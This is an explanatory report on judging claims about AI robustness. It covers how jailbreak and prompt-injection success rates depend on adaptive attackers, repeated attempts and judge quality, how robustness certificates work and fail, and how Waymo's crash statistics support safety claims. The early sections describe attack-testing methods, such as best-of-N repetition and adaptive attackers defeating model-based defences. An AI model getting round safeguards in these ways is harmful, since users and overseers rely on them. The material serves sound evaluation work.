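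Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine configurations against more than 20,000 attacks by an automated attacker that changed its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used ordinary program code to check each response before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the check only had to find particular secrets, which code can search for fairly easily. Harmful advice would be harder to catch this way because it has no fixed wording.

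*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) presents a defence that stopped 94 percent of a fixed set of injected instructions and 87 percent when the attackers adapted. This is a much smaller drop than those Nasr and colleagues found, although the defence's own developers ran the test and outside attackers may do better. In a neighbouring field, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences meant to stop people from reconstructing a model's training images. It finds that simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more against most of these defences.

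### Counting the attempts

An attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 1 percent, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 10 percent with 10 attempts, 63 percent with 100, and 98 percent with 392.

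*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported a success rate of 89 percent for a new jailbreak and 31 percent for an established one. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and judged only the most promising one. For the established method, they generated a single response per request. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show that the new method is better.

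The formula assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. Suppose testers try 100 harmful requests once each and one succeeds. Every request might have a 1 percent chance per attempt, in which case trying each one 100 times would produce success on about 63 of them. Or one request might always work and the other 99 never, in which case further attempts would gain the attacker nothing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests succeeded almost every time, others only rarely, and a large share never did in 100 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request as having its own unknown chance of success. When requests differ like this, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the danger of repetition.

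A measured attack success rate can understate the risk from attackers who learn from their failures. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports tests of four defences on two models. Attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points once the attacker could try again. On one of the models, most of the rise remained even when the attacker never saw the responses, so extra attempts seem to have mattered more there than learning.

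Even an unskilled attacker can get a harmful response by repeating a request, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. None succeeded in the basic test. When they sent each request 100 times, half produced at least one response that an automated judge classified as harmful.

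That result depends on the judge. With a cruder judge, which counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the figure was 100 percent, although some of the responses were incoherent or irrelevant. For one type of attack, the average success rate over three models was 96.0 percent with the crude judge and 2.7 percent with the stricter one. Many of the responses only restated the request. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can also distort comparisons between systems. In their example, two systems actually fail half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of the responses from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured failure rates are 60 and 46 percent.

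The requests themselves may also be a poor test. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. A model that answers it has done nothing dangerous, but the test counts the answer as a failure.

A claim that attacks succeed 1 percent of the time is nearly meaningless to the public unless the developer gives the number of attempts. If a company lets people try as often as they like, it should publish the success rate after many attempts as well as after one, and explain what counted as a success.

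### Looking for weak spots

An average can hide inputs on which a model fails easily. Jung and Szyller's paper, from November 2026, describes an audit designed to expose them. It first distinguishes empirical claims from certified ones. An empirical claim, such as "90 percent robust accuracy", rests on the results of attacks. A single new adversarial example cannot refute that figure, because it already allows for failures on 10 percent of inputs. A certified claim rests on a proof that changing a particular input by up to a given distance cannot change the model's output, so one counterexample within that distance refutes it.

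For the audit, Jung and Szyller gave wrong labels to a small share of the training pictures and called these pictures canaries. They mostly chose pictures that an earlier model seemed likely to misclassify after a small change, and gave each one the wrong label that this model scored highest. They then trained a new model with one of the usual defences and checked which of the wrong labels it had learned. For those canaries, they searched for small changes that would make the model give the correct label. If a tiny change is enough, the model's behaviour around that picture is fragile.

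The table gives their main results for three defences based on adversarial training, with canaries making up 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures.

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary pictures | Wrong labels learned | Learned labels reversed by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

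The three models look almost equally robust on the ordinary measures but differ considerably on the canaries. Jung and Szyller also audited two certified defences. No attack succeeded within a certified distance, so the audit did not refute any certificate. But the certificates covered much smaller distances for canaries than for ordinary pictures (0.06 against 0.45 on average for one of the defences). For the other defence, about 4.6 percent of canaries had a certified distance of zero, so their certificates guaranteed nothing.

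Telling the public that the first model "fails 91 percent of the time" would be a mistake. The attack on a canary pushes the model back towards the correct answer, which is probably easier than pushing it away, because the rest of the training data supports that answer. When Jung and Szyller picked the canaries at random instead, the model learned only 13 percent of the false labels, but attacks still reversed 85 percent of those it had learned. Part of the gap between 37 and 91 percent may therefore come from the false labels and not from finding weak spots. The audit is more useful for comparing defences or deciding where to look next. It also requires control over the training data, so outsiders can't run it on a finished product.

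### What a leaderboard score tells a user

In April 2026 the leading model on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ordinary model on the same list scores 0, and the entry for the 2018 method that withstood Athalye and colleagues' attacks scores 44.04 percent. Researchers have made progress, but changes that people would hardly notice still fool the leading model on about 20 percent of the pictures, and it misclassifies about another 6 percent without any attack.

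Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The leading robust model classifies 93.68 percent of them correctly. *VanillaBench* (2026), which aims to show this loss, uses an ordinary model with 99.44 percent accuracy as its reference. The robust model therefore makes about eleven times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Some of the difference comes from the models' designs, but *VanillaBench* finds a substantial loss even between models of the same design. A developer who advertises accuracy under attack should also report accuracy on unaltered pictures.

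The score is of little use to someone using a deployed product. The product probably uses a different model on larger pictures with more categories, and its attackers may prefer stickers to faint changes in every pixel. Carlini and colleagues think a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too, so a low score is a good reason to worry. A high score is a weaker reason for confidence, because a model that withstands small pixel changes may still fail against realistic attacks.

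The leaderboard also tests models in isolation. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked on machine learning at European start-ups. They tended to describe security in terms of whole workflows with several components. This view is closer to what a user needs to know, because safety depends on the whole system.

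### Judging a published attack result

A reader does not need to repeat an attack to judge how much the result is worth. Five questions help:

- Did the attackers adapt to the defence? Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers full details of it. If a company mentions only a standard list of attacks, its figure is probably too favourable.
- How many attempts did they have? In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, an attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings. It trailed by 50 points after they changed the number of attempts and how the attacks used them.
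- Who did the testing? A developer has an interest in a low attack success rate and may stop looking too soon. Outside testers are more convincing if they chose their own attacks and were free to publish what they found.
- Which version did they test? *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses* reports that GPT-5.4 leaked every secret within 10 rounds, but a later model might do better or worse. The company should also say whether the test included the filters and other safeguards that customers get.
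- Which failures did the company disclose? A 2 percent rate could consist of rude jokes or of instructions for making a weapon. Publishing working attacks can help criminals, but a company can still give the number of failures of each kind and their severity, and show the details to a regulator.

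## Proving robustness with certificates

A certificate proves (sometimes with a stated small chance of error) that no change to an input within a given distance can alter the model's output, even a change that no attacker has thought of yet. It therefore sets a lower limit on the model's robustness, whereas an attack test gives only an upper limit.

A program called a certifier does the calculation. A sound certifier never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the distance. Most certifiers are incomplete, meaning they sometimes fail to certify an input that is robust. Developers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the certifier can certify at a stated distance. If a model's certified accuracy is 60 percent and the best known attack reduces its accuracy to 70 percent, its true robust accuracy on those inputs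 is between 60 and 70 percent.

The distance is usually Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. When values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 would allow an attacker to change one value by all 255 brightness steps, ten values by 80 steps, 100 values by 25 or 1,000 values by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

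### Bound propagation

The most direct way to get a certificate is to replace each number in the picture with a range and work out the range of possible outputs. Suppose a tiny model takes two values, *a* and *b*, and answers "stop sign" whenever the score 2*a* − *b* is above zero. In the photograph *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. This is above zero, so no permitted change can alter the answer.

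A real network has many layers, and the certifier passes the ranges through them one by one. The ranges tend to become too wide because the method does not track how some values depend on each other. If a value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the network subtracts it from itself, the answer is always 0, but simple range arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. After enough layers, the final range may include a wrong answer that no attacker could produce, and the certifier then cannot issue a certificate.

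Exact methods avoid this, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, so the time they need can rise steeply as networks grow. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports that leading methods for checking an already trained network could need five minutes per picture to settle at most 80 percent of cases, even on a small network.

### Lipschitz limits

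Developers can instead limit how fast the model's scores can change. A network has a Lipschitz constant *L* if moving the input by some distance never moves the scores by more than *L* times that distance. The certified radius then follows from the lead of the top label over the runner-up:

radius = (top score − runner-up's score) / (*L*√2)

The √2 allows for the top score falling while the second-highest rises. With a lead of 0.6 and an *L* of 1, the radius is about 0.42. The certifier uses only the scores the model has already calculated, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

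A large lead doesn't guarantee much robustness unless *L* is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same photograph. The ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, but a change of only about 0.07 eliminated it. The network built with an *L* of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Any network made of standard layers has a Lipschitz constant, unless it includes attention layers, which the transformers behind chatbots rely on. The easy way to estimate a network's constant is to multiply those of all its layers. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the estimate is 1,024, and the radius shrinks accordingly. Designers avoid this with layers that rotate their inputs without stretching them, so every constant is 1, and so is their product. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this approach in *LipNeXt* to train networks with up to two billion parameters, while most earlier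 systems of this kind had 32 million or fewer. Attention layers remain an obstacle, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those for other image networks.

### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however large, because it never looks inside. It turns the model into a voting system. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, lets the model label each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues certify the vote as follows:

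1. Make 100 noisy copies of the photograph and note the label that the model chooses most often.
2. Make another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often the model chooses that label.
3. Calculate a cautious lower limit for the label's true share of the vote, *p*_A, to allow for luck in the sampling. Assume that all other votes go to a single rival, so that its share *p*_B is 1 − *p*_A.
4. If *p*_A is above one half, work out the radius. Otherwise, decline to certify.

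The radius is

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, a share of 0.9 becomes 1.28 and a share of 0.1 becomes −1.28. With noise of 0.5, a top label with at least 0.9 of the vote and a runner-up with at most 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

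The formula holds even for the worst possible model. An attacker who shifts the photograph also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. In the worst case, a straight boundary runs across the attacker's path, with 90 percent of the cloud on the near side. The boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, or 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. A shift of that size makes the vote a tie, and a smaller one leaves the original label ahead. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger guarantee is possible from this information alone, because for any larger shift, some model with the same vote shares would change its label.

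The chance of a false certificate is set at 0.1 percent or less, so a company that certifies 1,000 photographs this way should expect at most about one false certificate. The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8 times the noise, or 1.9 in this example. More noise allows larger radii but makes the photographs harder to recognise.

The calculation took 110 seconds per picture on a single graphics card in 2019, which is far too slow for a moving car. Voting with only 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, so a developer could certify a set of test pictures in advance and use the quick vote on the road. The certificates apply only to the vote and would not cover a product that used the underlying model without it.

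### Faults in the certifying program

A robustness certifier based on a correct theorem can still fail if its program is faulty. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that attackers could exploit earlier certifiers for one kind of Lipschitz network. According to Brau and colleagues, in one demonstration a model had certificates for 98.42 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits, but some of the certified digits had adversarial examples within the certified distance.

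One cause is a common shortcut for estimating *L* that approaches the true value from below. If the program stops at 1.6 when the true value is 2, every radius comes out 25 percent too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved mathematically that the program itself is correct. A company that advertises certificates ought to say whether anyone has checked its certifier this way, or at least attacked the certified inputs.

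### What certification costs

The table compares the largest LipNeXt models with Cohen and colleagues' smoothed models from 2019. ImageNet's pictures are larger than CIFAR-10's and fall into a thousand categories.

| Model | Pictures | Distance | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
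| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |

Certification still lowers accuracy. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, LipNeXt makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the ordinary model that *VanillaBench* uses as its reference. On ImageNet, the old smoothed model also does better than LipNeXt at a distance of 1.0. However, LipNeXt's certificates require only one run of the model and no sampling.

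Mangal and colleagues argue that this loss is not inevitable. They prove that if pictures from different categories are always far enough apart, some function is perfectly accurate, robust and easy to certify. But they acknowledge that the proof gives no practical way to find such a function.

### Why a certified model may not be secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main objection is that researchers often describe a certificate as giving the distance to the nearest adversarial example, when it gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label. The two are the same only if the current label is right. If the model has mislabelled a photograph, the certificate applies to the wrong label. If an attacker has already altered the photograph, the nearest input with a different label may be the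 original, and the certificate then guarantees that smaller changes will not undo the attack.

A classifier can ignore its input and still have every prediction certified. One such classifier always gives the same label, with an expected vote share of 0.75 against 0.25 for the runner-up. With noise of 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a radius of about 0.34. The certificates are all valid because the label never changes, but the classifier is useless. A company could truthfully advertise that it had certified 100 percent of the system's predictions, even though the classifier's certified accuracy on ten equally common categories would be 10 percent. This is a good reason to ignore any count of certified predictions that doesn't also require them to be correct.

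Cullen and colleagues also object that a radius means little without context, since a radius of 2 might include every other picture in the collection or none of them. They add that certificates can help attackers, who can use a published radius to rule out places to search, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. That restriction seems compatible with public reporting if the company publishes overall certified accuracy and keeps the radii of individual inputs private.

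Their last worry is that the word "guarantee" will lead a company with certified models to see no need for other security measures, and that certificates will end up as "security theater". This is a prediction about how people will behave, and they call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations.

### The choice of distance

A certified radius can become much smaller when converted from one measure of distance to another. If an attacker changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by the same amount *c*, the Euclidean distance is *c* × √3072, or about 55.4*c*. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees stability only up to 0.5 / 55.4, or about 0.009 per value, which is roughly 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps.

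The attacks on the RobustBench leaderboard may change every value by 8 brightness steps, which is a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 does not cover most of those attacks. LipNeXt's 81.7 percent is not comparable with the leaderboard's best score, because its distance of 0.14 converts to only about 0.65 of a brightness step per value.

The problem gets worse as pictures get larger. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of about a third of a step in every value. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) summarise proofs that standard smoothing cannot give large per-value guarantees for such pictures and stay accurate. They also found that measuring how quickly the vote shares change around the picture, as well as the shares themselves, might overcome this limit. Cohen and colleagues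 note in smoothing's defence that larger pictures remain recognisable under more noise, which allows larger Euclidean radii.

Even a small sticker can change an image by much more than these certificates cover. Turning a patch of 4 by 4 pixels from black to white moves the image a distance of about 6.9, several times the largest radius in the table. Rotating a sign slightly can also change many pixels a great deal, although any driver would still recognise it.

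### The case for certificates

Mangal and colleagues had defended this research two years earlier. They regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. They would like to certify that a model gives the same answer for all pictures that look alike to people, but nobody can formally define "look alike". A second model could measure the likeness, but then an attacker could fool both models at once. The distance between two pictures is a crude measure of likeness, but a program can analyze it. Researchers have also adapted the methods to rotations by limiting the angle instead of the change to each pixel.

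They also partly answer the objection about altered photographs. Suppose an attacker can move a photograph by at most 0.5, and the system checks every photograph it receives for a certificate of that size. If an altered photograph passes, the original lies within 0.5 of it, so the system must give both the same label and the attack fails. But an attacker who can move the photograph by 3 may push it so far into the region for "speed limit" that it also passes. Cullen and colleagues accept the argument for attackers who stay within the limit, so the disagreement is about whether attackers will stay within it.

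Attackers can also exploit a system that rejects uncertified inputs by creating inputs that fail the check, so that the system repeatedly gives no answer. In a car, getting no answer at the wrong moment might be dangerous too.

The evidence that certificates make whole systems safer is indirect. Mangal and colleagues cite work on vision-guided machines in which more accurate perception led to stronger proofs of system safety. They also cite a finding that models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are robust. They suggest, based on these findings, that improving robustness could make the system safer. This is plausible, but the link between robustness and accuracy is a correlation, and neither finding shows that adding certificates to a car would prevent crashes.

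Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is still protection, but think complacency could outweigh the benefit. A certificate that gives partial protection is worth having unless it leads users to neglect other defences. Whether it does depends on what the provider tells them, so the risk of complacency is a poor reason to stop developing certificates.

Some objections concern the mathematics. A certificate cannot establish that a label is correct, and it does not cover attackers who go beyond the radius or use a different kind of change. Better wording would not remove these limits, although new kinds of certificate might help with the last two. Other objections are to the word "guarantee", the radius given without context, and the implication that "certified" means "right". Companies can fix these presentation problems today by stating the attacker and distance the certificate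 covers, and the certified accuracy.

### "For this input", "for most inputs" and "on average"

A certificate applies to a single input, but the public usually wants to know about the whole product. Researchers have several ways of using certificates to support claims about a product, and these lead to quite different promises.

| Promise | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| For this input | "No change within 0.14 can alter the label of this photograph" | The label may be wrong, and other photographs may have no certificate |
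| For most inputs | "This is true, and the label is right, for about 82 percent of photographs like these" | Your photograph may be among the other 18 percent |
| On average | "We will wrongly approve at most 5 percent of inputs" | The mistakes may all fall on one kind of input |

Certified accuracy supports a claim about robustness "for most inputs." Mangal and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, no attacker who stays within the certified distance can push the model's accuracy on similar inputs below the certified accuracy. A figure measured on a finite test set also needs a margin for chance. Unlike a result from an attack test, certified accuracy will remain valid when better attacks are invented.

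Other researchers relax the requirement that *every* change within the distance must be harmless. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) criticises definitions that only require harmful changes to be rare. Nobody can test all the changes, so such a claim becomes the probability that a probability is below a tolerance, which few readers could interpret. The paper's alternative, "tower robustness", uses hypothesis tests to estimate how likely the model is to fail. It is named after a rule for combining nested averages into one.

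One number is easier to publish than three nested ones. But any measure of how rarely a change causes harm is much better suited to accidents than to attacks, because attackers search for the rare changes that do.

"On average" promises are attractive because they require little computation. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the compute-heavy smoothing check with a quick one, such as approving an input whenever the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. They use a sample of typical inputs to set a threshold strict enough that attacks within a given distance can cause only a limited share of false approvals. A false approval is an input that passes the check although an attacker has changed its label.

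On ImageNet, at a distance of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70 percent of pictures and ran the model 2,000 times for each. The quick check approved 56 percent with 51 runs per picture, 50 of them used to choose the label. When the system used the quick check first and full smoothing only after a rejection, it approved 72 percent with an average of 829 runs per picture.

In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. Zargarbashi and colleagues set the limit on false approvals at 5 percent of all inputs, and the measured error was 2.3 percent. Because the quick check approved only 56 percent of pictures, a limit of 5 percent of all inputs would allow almost 9 percent of the approved ones to be mistakes. The limit also does not apply to any particular category or group. If one input in twenty is a stop sign, a system could wrongly approve every stop sign and stay within the limit. The limit is also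 an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can push the true rate above it.

An average rate is a poor basis for reassuring patients with a rare disease unless the company also reports the rate for those patients separately, though an average may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs.

### A certificate in plain words

Suppose the developer of the road-sign model from earlier uses smoothing on a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, and the vote for "stop sign" gives the radius of 0.64. The technical statement would be: "The smoothed classifier is constant within an ℓ₂ radius of 0.64 at this input, with confidence 99.9 percent." A lay reader could be told:

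"If someone changes this photograph by no more than 2 brightness steps out of 255 in any colour value, our system will not switch from 'stop sign' to another sign, though it may decline to answer. The chance that we are wrong is at most about 2 in 1,000."

The figure of 2 steps comes from dividing 0.64 by 55.4, which gives about 2.9 steps, and rounding down because stored colour values are whole numbers. The certificate also covers larger changes to fewer values, so the developer has proved slightly more than the sentence states. The "2 in 1,000" is the sum of a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate and a 0.1 percent chance that the vote on the altered photograph goes wrong, if the developer holds the second chance to that level.

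The developer should add: "We have not proved that 'stop sign' is the right answer, and our proof does not cover stickers, fog or any other photograph." Otherwise, many readers would probably think the sentence means the car can read stop signs.

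## Turning test results and operating records into failure rates

A certificate for one photograph cannot show how often a product fails in everyday use. To estimate the failure rate, developers test the product many times under realistic conditions, or study its record after release, and count the failures. They then work out which rates could plausibly have produced that count.

### What a run without failures proves

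Suppose the road-sign model reads 1,000 ordinary signs correctly. Its failure rate could be zero, or just low enough for 1,000 tests to miss. If each test has the same chance *p* of failure, independently of the others, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual approach is to find the value of *p* at which a clean run would still happen 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

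Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The statistical rule of three gives 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time.

For 1,000 tests the limit is 0.3 percent. The developer can therefore claim "probably fewer than 3 failures per 1,000 signs", but not "no failures". A claim of one failure in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. A thousand tests are almost useless for that target, since a model that fails once per 1,000 signs, a thousand times too often, would still have a 37 percent chance of passing them all.

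Each failure raises the limit, to about 4.7/*n* after one and 6.3/*n* after two. A developer who finds one misread sign therefore needs 4.7 million tests instead of 3 million to support the same claim. Restarting the count after a failure doesn't solve this, because a set of tests can be free of failures by chance. If the true failure rate is 0.3 percent, a developer who runs 20 separate sets of 1,000 tests has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one set with no failures to report.

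The tests also have to be independent. A thousand video frames of the same stop sign are closer to one test than to a thousand.

### Testing the right mix of situations

A failure rate applies only to a particular operational profile, which is the set of situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. The overall rate is the average of the failure rates in each situation, weighted by that situation's share of use.

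Suppose the road-sign model misreads 0.1 percent of signs by day and 2 percent at night. If 99 percent of the test photographs show daylight, the measured failure rate will be about 0.12 percent. For a delivery company that does 30 percent of its driving at night, the same model's failure rate will be 0.67 percent, more than five times as high. Even if the model reads all 1,000 signs in a test correctly, it could still be misreading up to 26 percent of signs at night if only 10 of those signs were photographed at night.

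An image model's operational profile is hard to estimate because it covers every picture the camera might take. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, found only two earlier studies that explicitly used an operational profile to test machine-learning components, although the practice is well established for conventional software. They also consider a reliability estimate unconvincing if it ignores robustness. Their method therefore estimates how often the model fails in small regions around inputs and weights each region by how often real inputs fall there.

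Dong and colleagues distinguish this kind of testing from debugging, in which testers look for as many failures as possible. A tester who finds 50 failures by searching for them learns a lot about what to fix, but can't divide 50 by the number of attempts to get the failure rate in ordinary use.

A failure rate calculated from ordinary tests doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose inputs that ordinary use almost never produces. No number of ordinary tests can establish an upper limit on the attacker's success rate.

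A software update can also invalidate a failure rate estimated from earlier tests, because those tests were of a different system. Waymo's software changes often. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report submitted in March that lists version 10 of the driving system, and Platform Aeronaut's copy of a report from May lists version 11. A developer can carry evidence over from one version to the next only with a good argument that the update has not made anything worse.

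### How many miles a claim about deaths requires

Road deaths are so rare per mile that a test based on the rule of three has to cover a very long distance. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

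Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before release. That is still true, although 275 million miles no longer seems so far. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover that distance in about 16 months. But it drives those miles as a commercial service, after the decision to release the cars.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. This is so close to 275 million that a company or journalist might be tempted to announce that Waymo had nearly proved its cars as safe as human drivers on deaths. However, there had been at least two fatal crashes:

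- In January 2025, an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light in San Francisco when a speeding SUV caused a six-car pile-up. One person died, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports that another car then ran over and killed the motorcyclist, and its driver fled.

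Neither account suggests that the Waymo was to blame. But the human death rate includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so leaving out these two crashes would bias the comparison. Counting both deaths raises the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 578 million.

The units differ too, because the American rate counts deaths, while a fleet's record counts every car involved in a fatal crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives figures for human drivers in four of the five areas. Excluding motorways, these work out at 2.2 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The chance of two or fewer would be about 6 percent, so Waymo's record is promising but could still be luck.

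Waymo does not claim a reduction in deaths and says it has not driven far enough to show one. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, in Dallas in August. That death falls outside both the period and the five areas.

### Waymo's record on serious injuries

Serious injuries are common enough to measure. Waymo's 95 percent reduction amounts to 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, which implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. The category includes deaths, so the San Francisco and Tempe crashes are presumably two of the three.

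Three crashes is a small count, and chance could easily have made it one or six. A 95 percent confidence interval covers the long-run averages that could plausibly have produced a count of 3. It runs from 0.62, where the chance of 3 or more crashes is only 2.5 percent, to 8.77, where the chance of 3 or fewer is only 2.5 percent. Dividing both averages by 58 gives 1 percent and 15 percent of the human rate, so the reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent.

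This treats the human benchmark as exact. The benchmark comes from billions of miles of driving, so its random error is small enough to ignore. It could still be biased, but it would have to be more than six times too high for equal safety to fall within the interval.

The count of serious-injury crashes could change, because Waymo marks a possible one as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a collision in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026, in which an SUV hit a stopped Waymo and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Adding one more crash to the count would lower the reduction from 95 percent to 93 percent.

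The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo responds that splitting the data by version would leave too little for each one, that safety researchers often pool data from similar systems, and that most of the miles are recent. The first two points explain why Waymo pools the data, but they are not evidence that the current version is as safe as the average one.

Earlier editions of the page provide better evidence. The edition covering the period to December 2025 reported 92 percent fewer serious crashes for Waymo, a difference of 35, which also implies 3 actual crashes. Over the next six months, human drivers would have had about 20 more serious crashes, while Waymo's count did not rise. By the rule of three, these months alone suggest a reduction of at least 85 percent, if no pending police report adds to the count. There may have been several versions even in those six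 months.

### When a city's "100 percent fewer" means little

Waymo also publishes results for each area. The expected numbers below come from its published rates, and the last column gives the chance of so few serious crashes at the human rate.

| Area | Million miles | Expected | Actual | Waymo's figure | Chance at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32.6 | 2 | 94% fewer | Below 0.0001% |
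| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 100% fewer | 0.004% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 90% fewer | 0.08% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 100% fewer | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 100% fewer | 15% |

Three areas have the same perfect score, but the strength of the evidence behind it differs greatly. If crashes happen independently, the chance of having none is *e*^−λ, where λ is the expected number. For Atlanta, λ is 1.9, so average drivers would have about a 15 percent chance of covering the same distance without a crash.

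The rule of three leads to the same conclusion. A record with no crashes rules out only rates at which at least 3 crashes would have been expected. Atlanta's record therefore can't rule out a serious-crash rate up to 58 percent higher than that of human drivers. A headline announcing that Waymo had eliminated serious crashes in Atlanta would go far beyond the evidence, even though the count behind it is correct.

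Waymo was more careful when it first published results for Atlanta, which ran through March 2026. It wrote that typical drivers would have had roughly 1.2 serious crashes and its cars had none, but it claimed statistical significance only for crashes that deployed airbags or caused any injury. The evidence on injuries is much stronger. By June, the published rates imply about 7 injury crashes in Atlanta, compared with 56 expected.

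Results from the other cities also make it likely that the cars are safer than human drivers in Atlanta. A fair statement would be: "Our cars have had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Average drivers would have had about two, so it is too early to say how much safer we are there."

### An outside count of Waymo's crashes

Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. In a July 2026 study, they examined how often Waymo's cars have crashes that people would normally report to the police. This is hard to determine because, until June 2025, the federal regulator required companies to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers report far less.

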